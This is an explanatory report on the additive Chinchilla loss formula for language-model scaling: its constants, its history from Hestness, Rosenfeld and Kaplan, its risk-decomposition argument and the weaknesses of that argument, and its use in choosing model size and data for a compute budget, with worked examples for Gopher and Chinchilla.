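# The additive Chinchilla loss formula: its uses, its quality of fit and its theoretical basis

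## What does the formula say about a language model's loss?

The additive Chinchilla loss formula is an equation that predicts how well a language model will perform at the end of training from two quantities: the size of the model and the amount of text in the training run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed it at the AI laboratory DeepMind after training more than 400 models. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they then built to test their advice on model size. In symbols:

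L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of error. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, estimated by fitting the formula to the losses of finished runs. The formula became the default tool for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, but researchers dispute whether it should be. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, write that the formula often fits poorly and "lacks theoretical support", and they recommend replacing it.

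### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The web pages used for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

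For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. L is the average of this loss over many tokens, called the cross-entropy and measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257, the size that Kaplan and colleagues used, would have a loss of 10.8. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of roughly 1.92, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens is about one in seven.

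N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. In the runs behind the formula, the models were trained on less than one pass of the available text, so D measures the amount of fresh data as well as the length of training. For the same reason, Hoffmann and colleagues could use the training loss as a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text.

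Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, and a simple rule ties it to the other two:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting the operations needed for each token. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. This rule leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text the model attends to at once, but they are a small share of the total when the model is wide enough relative to that length. Hoffmann and colleagues counted operations in more detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

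Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the same calculation as one way for developers to check whether a model reaches the compute thresholds in EU law. In one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations.

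The rule is ambiguous for "mixture-of-experts" models, which route each token through only part of the network, because N could mean all the parameters or only the active ones. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, counts only the active ones. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token. With 33 trillion training tokens, the active count gives about 10²⁵ operations, and the full count would overstate that more than thirtyfold. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so N is unambiguous there.

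### Power laws, with and without a floor

A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = K/x^p for some constants K and p. Multiplying x by a fixed factor then always multiplies y by another fixed factor. If doubling x cuts y by 5%, the next doubling cuts what remains by 5%, however large x has become. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log K − p log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −p when both axes are logarithmic.

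For models trained on plentiful data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss with a power law, L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant, so each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. This law cannot hold indefinitely, because the loss would approach zero as the model grew, and no predictor can be certain of the next word in every text. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve had to flatten eventually, though their data showed no sign of it yet. Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the losses of models of images, video and mathematics with a power law plus a constant. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the part above it the reducible loss.

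Adding a constant to a power law bends its straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and the reducible loss halves with every tenfold increase in x, going from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The reducible loss is a perfect power law with an exponent of 0.30. The total loss goes from 2.5 to 2.1, 1.9 and 1.8, falling by 16%, then 10%, then 5%, so its curve levels off on logarithmic axes. A straight line through the first two totals would give an exponent of 0.08, and one through the last two would give 0.02. Subtracting the floor makes the line straight again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows this with the equation log(L − floor) = log A − α log C, where C is any one measure of scale.

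This mistake is easy to make with real data. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. Subtracting a floor before fitting is also difficult, because the floor is uncertain and the result depends heavily on it. Large models have little reducible loss, so a slight error in the floor distorts the slope badly.

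### What the five constants do

The additive formula has one floor and two power laws, one in N and one in D.

E is the irreducible loss, the loss that remains when N and D are both unlimited. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, which is the average surprise left for a predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that cross-entropy loss always equals this entropy plus a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so the best possible loss is the entropy. But E is extrapolated from a fit, and it equals the entropy only if an infinitely large model with infinite data would match the true distribution exactly. Henighan and colleagues state this assumption for the irreducible loss in their own work.

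It is safer to think of E as the loss floor for a particular kind of model on a particular kind of text than as the entropy of natural language. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that natural language has no true generating process from which to define its entropy. When they fitted the same formula to two-layer networks with a 100-token context, on a different collection of text, they got an E of 2.80, compared with the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

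A and α set the size term, A/N^α, which is the loss that comes from the model being finite and would remain even with unlimited data. B and β set the data term, B/D^β, which is the loss that comes from stopping after a finite amount of training on a finite sample. The exponents determine how fast each term shrinks, while A and B determine how large it is to begin with. A and B mean little on their own because they describe unrealistic cases. A, for example, is the size term of a model with a single parameter, far smaller than any language model used in practice.

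The 2022 paper gives rounded constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values in comments in that paper's source files: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The extra digits matter because D is so large. At 100 billion tokens, rounding β down to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13%.

For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the calculation goes like this:

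- Size term: 70 billion raised to the power 0.3392 is about 4,770, and 406.4 / 4,770 ≈ 0.085.
- Data term: 1.4 trillion raised to the power 0.2849 is about 2,890, and 410.7 / 2,890 ≈ 0.142.
- Loss: 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 ≈ 1.92.

Nearly nine tenths of the predicted loss is a constant floor that scaling cannot reduce. Scaling up can reduce only the remaining 0.227 nats, and it does so slowly. Doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^−0.3392, or 0.79, and lowers the loss from 1.921 to 1.903. Doubling D multiplies the data term by 0.82 and lowers the loss to 1.895. Either step doubles the compute, since C ≈ 6ND, so with these constants the same compute reduces the loss more when spent on extra tokens, by 0.025 nats against 0.018. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the two gains are almost equal, at about 0.017 nats each. Halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters,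 and halving the data term takes 11.4 times as many tokens.

The formula limits how far the loss can fall when only model size or only training data grows. With unlimited data, the loss of a model of Chinchilla's size would approach 1.779, because the model-size term stays the same. With Chinchilla's data and an unlimited model size, the loss would approach 1.836.

### Additivity

N appears in one term and D in the other, and the formula simply adds them. The consequence is a strong claim about training: the benefit of extra parameters, in nats, is the same whatever the amount of data. The same constants give these losses for two model sizes and three amounts of data:

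| Training tokens | 70 billion parameters | 140 billion parameters | Gain from doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 2.307 | 2.289 | 0.018 |
| 140 billion | 2.053 | 2.035 | 0.018 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.903 | 0.018 |

The two models in the top row have far fewer training tokens than parameters, which is unusual. Under the additive formula, adding 70 billion parameters to a model of a given size lowers its loss by the same amount however many tokens it is trained on. The formula therefore rules out that extra parameters help less when data is scarce, which one might expect, and that larger models gain more from each extra token.

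Under the formula, the loss changes with N at the rate −αA/N^(α+1), which does not depend on D. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how much the effect of one variable depends on the level of the other, is therefore zero. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skaling* that it is zero for every formula that adds a function of N to a function of D, and they report measurements in which it is not zero. If the mixed derivative really is nonzero, changing the exponents or replacing the power laws with another function of N and another of D would not solve the problem.

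The formula's additivity also shows when we compare it with a more modest description of the same runs. For a fixed amount of data D, we vary only the model size N and fit a power law plus a constant to the loss: L = E_D + A_D/N^(α_D). The subscripts indicate that all three constants are fitted separately for each D. We can also fix N and vary D. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that these one-variable fits describe the evidence best.

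The additive formula is a restricted form of the one-variable fits. If it holds, A_D and α_D are the same at every D, and only the floor changes, as E + B/D^β. (With the 2022 constants, the floor is 1.968 at 140 billion tokens and 1.836 at 1.4 trillion.) The curves for different amounts of data then all have the same shape, shifted up or down. Separate curves fitted at ten values of D have thirty constants in total, and the formula has only five, so the separate curves must fit at least as closely. But they give no prediction at an eleventh value of D, while the additive formula covers every combination of N and D, including combinations much larger than anyone has trained.

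### Three things to ask of it

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose N and D. For this, the formula only has to be right about which N and D give the lowest loss, and it can be wrong about much else. For example, the value of E doesn't affect the choice, because adding 0.1 to every predicted loss would leave the best model size unchanged.

Predicting the loss of a planned run is more demanding. E has to be accurate because it makes up most of the predicted loss. For anyone who plans to train a small model on an unusually large amount of text, the formula also has to be accurate away from the best allocation. But the equation doesn't have to mean anything for this purpose, and a neural network fitted to the same losses would do if its predictions were closer.

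The remaining question is whether the formula correctly describes learning, with a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data each raising a model's loss separately, by its own power law. Barkeshli and colleagues accept that the formula is useful for finding compute-optimal allocations, but they find that it often predicts losses significantly less accurately than other methods do, and they see no theoretical reason to believe it. The last point matters most for extrapolation, because a curve that merely happens to fit today's runs may not fit a run a thousand times larger.

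## Where did the formula come from, and what argument was given for it?

A formula that adds a power law in model size to a power law in data appeared in 2019, in work on image classifiers and small language models. A few months later, Kaplan and colleagues chose a formula in which size and data interact. Hoffmann and colleagues returned to the sum in 2022 and gave an argument for it. The argument starts from an exact identity about prediction error but needs extra assumptions to reach the formula.

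### Power laws in one variable

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error falls as the training set grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model that did best on each piece. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, the error followed a power law in the amount of data once there was enough data for the model to do better than guessing.

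The measured exponents were surprisingly small. They lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas most earlier theory predicted 0.5 or 1. Language models were at the bottom of the range, with an exponent of about 0.066 for word-level models. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much at an exponent of 0.5. These language-model fits had no floor, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with the β of 0.28 in the additive formula. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but left its exponent almost unchanged.

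For translation, Hestness and colleagues also kept the model fixed while the data grew. The error then levelled off, and a power law plus a constant fitted it closely, with exponents of 0.36 for a model of 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one of 48 million. They interpreted the constant as the error left once a model has run out of capacity. Their speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. They had separate laws for how error and the best model size change as data grows, but no single formula for the error at any combination of model size and data.

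### The sum appears in 2019

Rosenfeld et al. (2019) looked for one in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They trained models on six image datasets and three text datasets, using 42 to 49 combinations of model size and dataset size for each. Error fell roughly as a power law and then levelled off, both when model size increased with the dataset fixed and when dataset size increased with the model fixed. These are the one-variable fits described in the previous section.

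Their route to a joint formula went through the floors. If a model grows without limit on a fixed dataset, the error that remains is the error due to limited data, and that error itself falls as a power law in data. The same holds with the roles reversed. So they wrote the loss as a sum, here in this report's letters:

L ≈ A(D)/N^α(D) + B(N)/D^β(N) + E

In this version the constants of the size term can still depend on the data, and those of the data term on the size. Rosenfeld and colleagues then considered what they called the simplified case, in which A, B, α and β are fixed numbers. This is exactly the additive formula, and it appeared about two and a half years before the Chinchilla paper.

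They didn't fit it on its own, however. The sum grows without limit as N or D approaches zero, while a model that has learned nothing should do about as well as random guessing. They therefore put the sum inside another function. If S stands for the sum and ε₀ for the error of a random guess, the function they fitted amounts to:

loss = ε₀ · S / √(S² + η²)

The constant η sets the point of transition from guessing to learning. When S is much larger than η, the loss is close to ε₀. When S is much smaller than η, the loss is close to S times a constant, so the formula is approximately additive. In between, the outer function is nonlinear in S, so the effects of size and data are no longer separate.

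In cross-validation, the formula's average relative error was below 1% on every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%. On the image dataset ImageNet and the text dataset WikiText-103, they also predicted the results of larger runs from models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and the mean and standard deviation of the errors were both under 5%. They claimed only that the formula was a good approximation, not that it was the true relationship.

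That caution was right, because the one-variable curves don't force the sum. Consider a formula with a product term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/(N^α D^β)

If either N or D is fixed, this is a power law in the other plus a constant, so it has the one-variable shapes that Rosenfeld and colleagues observed. It also has the right limits, but it isn't additive unless G is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose constant coefficients for simplicity and justified the choice by how well the result fitted.

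### Kaplan's coupled formula

Kaplan and colleagues, who described the 2019 formula as similar to their own, combined size and data differently:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

This formula has four constants and no floor. D also has a different meaning here. It is the size of a fixed dataset that the model may read many times, and each run ended when the loss on test text no longer improved. The formula mainly described overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental features of a limited dataset.

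They gave three principles for choosing the formula. First, changing the vocabulary or tokenization should multiply the loss by a constant, so the formula must allow for that rescaling. Second, it must reduce to the one-variable law (N_c/N)^α_N with unlimited data, and to (D_c/D)^α_D with an unlimited model. Third, for a fixed model and a large dataset, it should expand in integer powers of 1/D.

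The first two principles would also allow a plain sum, (N_c/N)^α_N + (D_c/D)^α_D. The requirement about powers of 1/D is what excludes it, because the data term in that sum falls as D^−0.103, which isn't a whole power of 1/D. In the coupled formula, the expansion for large D begins:

L ≈ (N_c/N)^α_N · [1 + α_D · (N/N_c)^(α_N/α_D) · D_c/D + …]

The penalty for limited data therefore shrinks as 1/D and is larger for larger models. With the fitted constants, training on 22 billion tokens instead of unlimited data raises the loss by about 0.012 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and by about 0.050 nats for a model with a billion. Under an additive formula, the two increases would be equal.

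Kaplan and colleagues argued for whole powers of 1/D because overfitting should follow the variance of the dataset, which falls as 1/D. They called this principle more speculative than their others, since it assumes that this source of variance outweighs others, such as the noise from small batches. A result from Barkeshli and colleagues gives it some support in a very simple case, where each token depends only on the one before. They showed that a learner that estimates the probabilities by counting pairs of tokens has an expected loss of E + B/D plus smaller terms in 1/D². But they also point to other situations where theory gives fractional powers of D, and they note that the field has not adopted Kaplan's formula.

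Kaplan and colleagues considered the formula's close fit its most important justification. It fitted well except on the smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens, where a full pass took only 40 updates. They also mentioned a more symmetric alternative with a separate outer exponent, but did not use it because it needs one more constant and has no expansion in whole powers of 1/D. Videau and colleagues revived a version of this alternative in 2026, with a floor added.

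The same 2020 paper also contains an additive formula, for models with plentiful data and a limited number of training steps:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S

S_min is the number of parameter updates, adjusted to what the run would have needed with very large batches. This sum is the closer predecessor of the Chinchilla formula, because when a model reads each token once, the number of tokens is the number of updates times the batch size, so a power law in steps is close to a power law in data. The fitted exponents were 0.077 for size and 0.76 for steps, and the formula again had no floor. Kaplan and colleagues used this sum rather than the coupled formula to derive how to divide compute between model size and training time. They acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws.

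*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, attributes the difference between Kaplan's coupled formula and Hoffmann's to the groups' starting points. Kaplan and colleagues listed behaviours they expected of the loss and looked for a formula that had them, while Hoffmann and colleagues divided the loss into sources of error.

### Hoffmann's risk decomposition

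Hoffmann and colleagues used the additive formula in the last of their 2022 paper's three methods for choosing a model's size, and they argue for it in an appendix. They cite Kaplan's work but neither of the two earlier studies, so as far as the paper records, the sum was inspired by what they call a "classical risk decomposition".

The risk of a predictor f, written L(f), is its average loss over the whole distribution of text, and not just over the training sample. The argument compares the risks of three predictors:

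- **f\*** is the Bayes predictor, which has the lowest risk of all possible functions. It gives each next token its true probability.
- **f_N** is the best transformer with N parameters. It has the lowest risk that any setting of those parameters could achieve, as if the search for that setting were perfect and the data unlimited.
- **f̄_(N,D)** is the model that training actually produces, after one pass over D tokens.

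One more predictor falls between the last two, the transformer of size N with the lowest loss on the D training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues don't give it a separate term because, they point out, a single pass over the tokens never reaches it. The trained model therefore falls short both because the sample is finite and because the optimizer stops early.

The loss of the trained model is then:

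L(N, D) = L(f\*) + [L(f_N) − L(f\*)] + [L(f̄_(N,D)) − L(f_N)]

This equation holds because the L(f\*) and L(f_N) terms cancel. It assumes nothing about transformers or text except that the three predictors exist. The first term is the Bayes risk, or the entropy of the text. The first bracket is the approximation gap, the extra loss from having only N parameters. The second bracket is the training gap, the extra loss from learning from D tokens in one pass. Neither gap can be negative, since f\* is the best of all functions and f_N is the best transformer of its size.

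Hoffmann and colleagues then replaced the Bayes risk with E, the approximation gap with A/N^α and the training gap with B/D^β. Nobody can check directly that each term matches its gap, because finding f_N for a real transformer would take unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. The only evidence for the formula is that the sum of the three terms fits the measured losses.

### The expected rates and the fitted exponents

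Hoffmann and colleagues expected the approximation gap to shrink as 1/N^(1/2). They took this rate from Siegel and Xu's *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2019), which covers networks with many common activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. But the rate is for two-layer networks, as Hoffmann and colleagues stress in their appendix, and the models they studied were transformers with ten or more layers.

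For the training gap, they relied on the theory of stochastic gradient methods, which adjust a model a little at a time using small random samples. They cited a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro for the claim that such methods converge no faster than 1/D^(1/2) but may reach that rate. They also expected the rate to be "dimension free", meaning independent of the number of parameters, citing Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014). On this basis, they assumed that the data term depends only on D.

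The fitted exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, both well below the expected one half. The difference is large over the ranges that matter to developers. With the fitted exponents, a thousandfold increase in data shrinks the data term by a factor of about 7, and a thousandfold increase in parameters shrinks the size term by a factor of about 10. With an exponent of one half, either term would shrink by a factor of about 32.

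Hoffmann and colleagues noted that both fitted exponents were below one half. They considered a low data exponent unsurprising, since they thought one half was the fastest possible rate, and suggested that future models and training methods should try to raise both exponents. This explanation is reasonable for the data term but harder to apply to the size term, where they had expected the gap to be proportional to 1/N^(1/2) and found a slower decline. Either the result for two-layer networks doesn't apply to transformers, or the fitted exponent doesn't measure the approximation gap.

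The theory gave a reason to choose power laws, but the fit didn't test its exponents, because α and β were free to take whatever values matched the runs. Five years earlier, Hestness and colleagues had similarly found power laws of roughly the expected shape, with exponents that no theory explained.

### Where the argument falls short of the formula

The main gap in the argument is that the training gap depends on N. Its two parts, L(f̄_(N,D)) and L(f_N), are both risks of models with N parameters. Nothing in the identity makes N cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so the exact statement is:

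L(N, D) = E + g(N) + h(N, D)

Deriving the additive formula from this requires assuming that h doesn't change with N and that g and h are both power laws.

An extreme case shows why h should change with N. Imagine a model so small that it can learn only how common each token is, regardless of context. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, smoothed counts from 10 billion tokens would bring its loss within a few millionths of a nat of the lowest it could reach. Its loss would still be very high, but nearly all of the reducible part would be approximation gap. The additive formula, with the 2022 constants, gives a training gap of 0.58 nats at 10 billion tokens for every model. This doesn't show that the formula fails in practice, because no one would train such a model and the fitted runs began at around 70 million parameters. But it suggests that smaller models need less data to approach their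 own limits. Videau and colleagues measured an interaction in the same direction in real training runs.

The appeal to dimension-free rates doesn't remove the problem. Bubeck presents those rates in a chapter on convex optimization, but the loss of a transformer is not convex in its parameters. Even for convex problems, the rates can depend on model size indirectly. A standard bound on the error remaining after t steps is RG/√t, where R is the distance from the starting point to the best solution and G is a limit on the size of the gradients. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, but R and G may well differ between a small model and a large one, in which case B would vary with N even if β did not. The bound is also only an upper limit, so the error itself need not follow a power law.

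A worked model makes the dependence on N explicit. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss with random noise in each update, might explain the shape of training curves. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, built a loss predictor on this idea. Their imaginary learner faces an endless list of independent directions in which it could improve, and direction n adds P/n^p to the loss at the start. A model with N parameters can learn only the first N directions. Each update multiplies its remaining error in direction n by 1 − γQ/n^q, where γ is the learning rate, so later directions take longer to learn. Without noise, the loss after K updates is:

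L = E + Σ(n > N) P/n^p + Σ(n ≤ N) (P/n^p) · (1 − γQ/n^q)^(2K)

The first sum is the approximation gap and depends only on N. The second is the noise-free part of the training gap and depends on both K and N, since N is its upper limit. Adding a parameter moves one direction from the first sum to the second. Suppose each update reduces the error in that direction by 0.1%. The model then realizes only 18% of the possible gain from the extra parameter after 100 updates, and nearly all of it after 5,000. So the parameter's value depends on how long training lasts, which the additive formula rules out. In the full model, the noise adds another sum over the same N directions. Li and Maddison regard the Chinchilla formula as an approximation to models of this family at large scale, with the noise left out.

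Batch size and learning rate also affect the training gap, since they affect what one pass over the data produces. Hoffmann and colleagues set the batch size by rules of thumb and matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run, so they could write the loss as a function of N and D alone. A and B therefore reflect how the models were trained, as well as the kind of model and text.

The decomposition also doesn't favour the additive formula over its rivals. Kaplan's coupled formula satisfies it too, with a Bayes risk of zero, an approximation gap of (N_c/N)^α_N and a training gap equal to the rest of the loss. So does the formula with a product term, as does any other formula in which the loss falls toward a limit as data grows and that limit falls toward a floor as models grow. Barkeshli and colleagues' complaint that the additive formula "lacks theoretical support" is therefore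 a fair criticism of the 2022 argument, which supports a floor and two kinds of shortfall but doesn't show that the two shortfalls are independent. The complaint applies less to later work, in which theorists have derived both power laws from simplified learning problems.

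## How does the formula tell a developer how large a model to train?

When compute is fixed, a larger model gets fewer training tokens, because C ≈ 6ND. With the additive formula, a developer can work out on paper which pair of N and D has the lowest predicted loss among those that use up the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in 2022 and also tried two methods that don't need the formula. The formula recommended a much smaller model than the other methods did, but the difference in predicted loss was tiny because loss changes very little near the best size.

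### Deriving the best allocation

Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula leaves a function of model size alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B · (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises, so the curve is U-shaped. It has a single minimum, which moves toward larger models as compute grows, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB · (6/C)^β · N^(β−1) = 0

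Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) gives a simple condition:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best allocation of compute, α times the size term equals β times the data term. If a developer makes the model 1% larger and keeps compute constant by using 1% fewer tokens, the size term shrinks by about α percent of its value and the data term grows by about β percent of its value. The larger model is better if the decrease is bigger than the increase, and at the optimum the two cancel. With the 2022 constants, the size term should be 0.84 times the data term at every budget. Chinchilla's size term is 0.085 and its data term is 0.142, a ratio of 0.60, so according to the formula it has too many parameters and was trained on too few tokens.

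Solving the condition for N and then D gives:

N = G · (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^b

with a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The allocation exponents a and b add up to 1. The exponent for model size, a, has β in its numerator. When β is large, the data term falls quickly as tokens are added, so a small increase in data keeps the two terms in balance and most of any new compute goes to parameters.

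Putting the best N and D back into the formula gives the lowest loss for each budget:

L = E + K · (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β)), where K = A/G^α + B·G^β

The exponent is 0.155 with the 2022 constants. It is smaller than both α and β because any increase in compute has to be shared between parameters and tokens. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 88 times the compute.

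Dividing D by N gives the tokens per parameter:

D/N = (1/G²) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

This ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget only if α = β. With the 2022 constants, α is slightly larger, so the ratio rises slowly, from 34 at 10²¹ operations to 93 at 10²⁶. Many developers know the Chinchilla result as a fixed rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes as the typical recommendation. That rule comes from one of the other two methods, not from the fitted formula.

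### The example of Gopher

Gopher was an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues asked what else its 5.76 × 10²³ operations could have bought. With the 2022 constants, the calculation goes like this:

- C/6 is 9.6 × 10²².
- αA is 137.9 and βB is 117.0. Their ratio, 1.178, raised to the power 1/0.6241 gives G ≈ 1.30.
- a is 0.2849/0.6241 ≈ 0.4565, and 9.6 × 10²² raised to that power is about 31 billion.
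- N is therefore 1.30 × 31 billion, or about 40 billion parameters.
- D is 9.6 × 10²² divided by N, or about 2.4 trillion tokens, which is 59 tokens per parameter.

For Gopher's compute budget, the formula recommends a model one seventh of Gopher's size, trained on eight times as much text. But Hoffmann and colleagues used that budget to train Chinchilla, whose 70 billion parameters are much closer to the sizes their other two methods recommended.

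### Two methods that don't use the formula

The first method takes the best allocation directly from training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of run. They smoothed the loss curves and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Power laws fitted to the sizes and token counts of those runs gave a = 0.50 and b = 0.50, so parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The rule of 20 comes from their projections with this method, which give 20 tokens per parameter for a model with 400 million parameters and 21 for one with a trillion.

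The four run lengths were necessary because of the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and a run that stops halfway through its schedule has a higher loss than one planned to be that short. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models, which made short runs look worse than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues give this as one reason why the 2020 paper favoured model size so heavily, with a = 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ operations, with one model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to Kaplan's optimum, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

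The other method uses IsoFLOP profiles, each of which compares models trained with the same amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, gave each one as many tokens as the budget allowed, and fitted a parabola to the losses. The bottom of the parabola gives the estimated best size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes gave a = 0.49 and b = 0.51. The same method gave a = 0.50 on a collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code. It is still in use, and *JTok* (2026) describes it in almost the same form. The method needs no formula for the whole loss surface, but a parabola only approximates each profile and can bias the result.

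| Method | a | b | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | just over 60 billion |
| Additive formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |

The gap widens with scale. For a model with a trillion parameters, the recommended amount of training data is 21 trillion tokens based on the training curves and 94 trillion based on the formula.

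The formula gives smaller models than the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used, and they attributed the difference to how they fitted it. Their procedure gives little weight to points that fit badly, and most of those came from small runs, so the large runs dominated the fit. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly with compute in the large runs than in the small ones. Besiroglu and colleagues later showed that the fit itself was faulty, and their refitted constants agree with the other two methods.

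In 2022, estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion for Chinchilla for reasons of data and computational efficiency. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens already included 1.24 passes through its main web collection and 3.4 through Wikipedia, and a 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have needed a trillion more tokens.

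Chinchilla then beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute, although Chinchilla also had a better optimizer. The result doesn't show which of the three methods was right, because nobody trained the 40-billion-parameter model for comparison.

### How flat the optimum is

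The choice between 40 and 70 billion parameters sounds important. But here is what the formula predicts, with the 2022 constants, for six ways of spending Gopher's compute:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss over the best choice (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 960 | 0.022 |
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 240 | 0.005 |
| 40.3 billion | 2.38 trillion | 59 | 0 |
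| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 20 | 0.003 |
| 140 billion | 0.69 trillion | 5 | 0.017 |
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 1.2 | 0.041 |

Even if the formula is exactly right that 40 billion parameters is best, choosing 70 billion raises the loss by only about 0.003 nats. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained five models of 1.1 billion parameters on different random subsets of their data, the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0026 nats. If runs at Gopher's scale vary as much, comparing one run of each size could easily give the wrong ranking.

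The flatness follows from the balance at the optimum. A small change in N lowers one term by as much as it raises the other, so only a second-order effect remains. If M stands for the balanced quantity, α times the size term, then near the best size N*:

extra loss ≈ ½ · (α+β) · M · [ln(N/N*)]²

For Gopher's compute, M is 0.035, and the extra loss is about 0.011 times the squared logarithm. Any size between about 25 and 66 billion parameters gives a loss within 0.0026 nats of the minimum. M is proportional to the reducible loss, so the loss curve gets flatter around its minimum as compute budgets grow. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same flattening in Meta's experiments and concludes that small changes in how compute is split between model size and training data would hardly affect Meta's largest model.

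A developer can therefore get a nearly optimal run from a formula with doubtful constants. For example, rounding α and β to 0.34 and 0.28 lowers the recommended model size for Gopher's compute from 40 to 32 billion parameters. Under the unrounded constants, training the smaller model raises the loss by less than 0.001 nats. A successful run is also weak evidence for the formula used to plan it, because quite different formulas would have led to almost the same loss.

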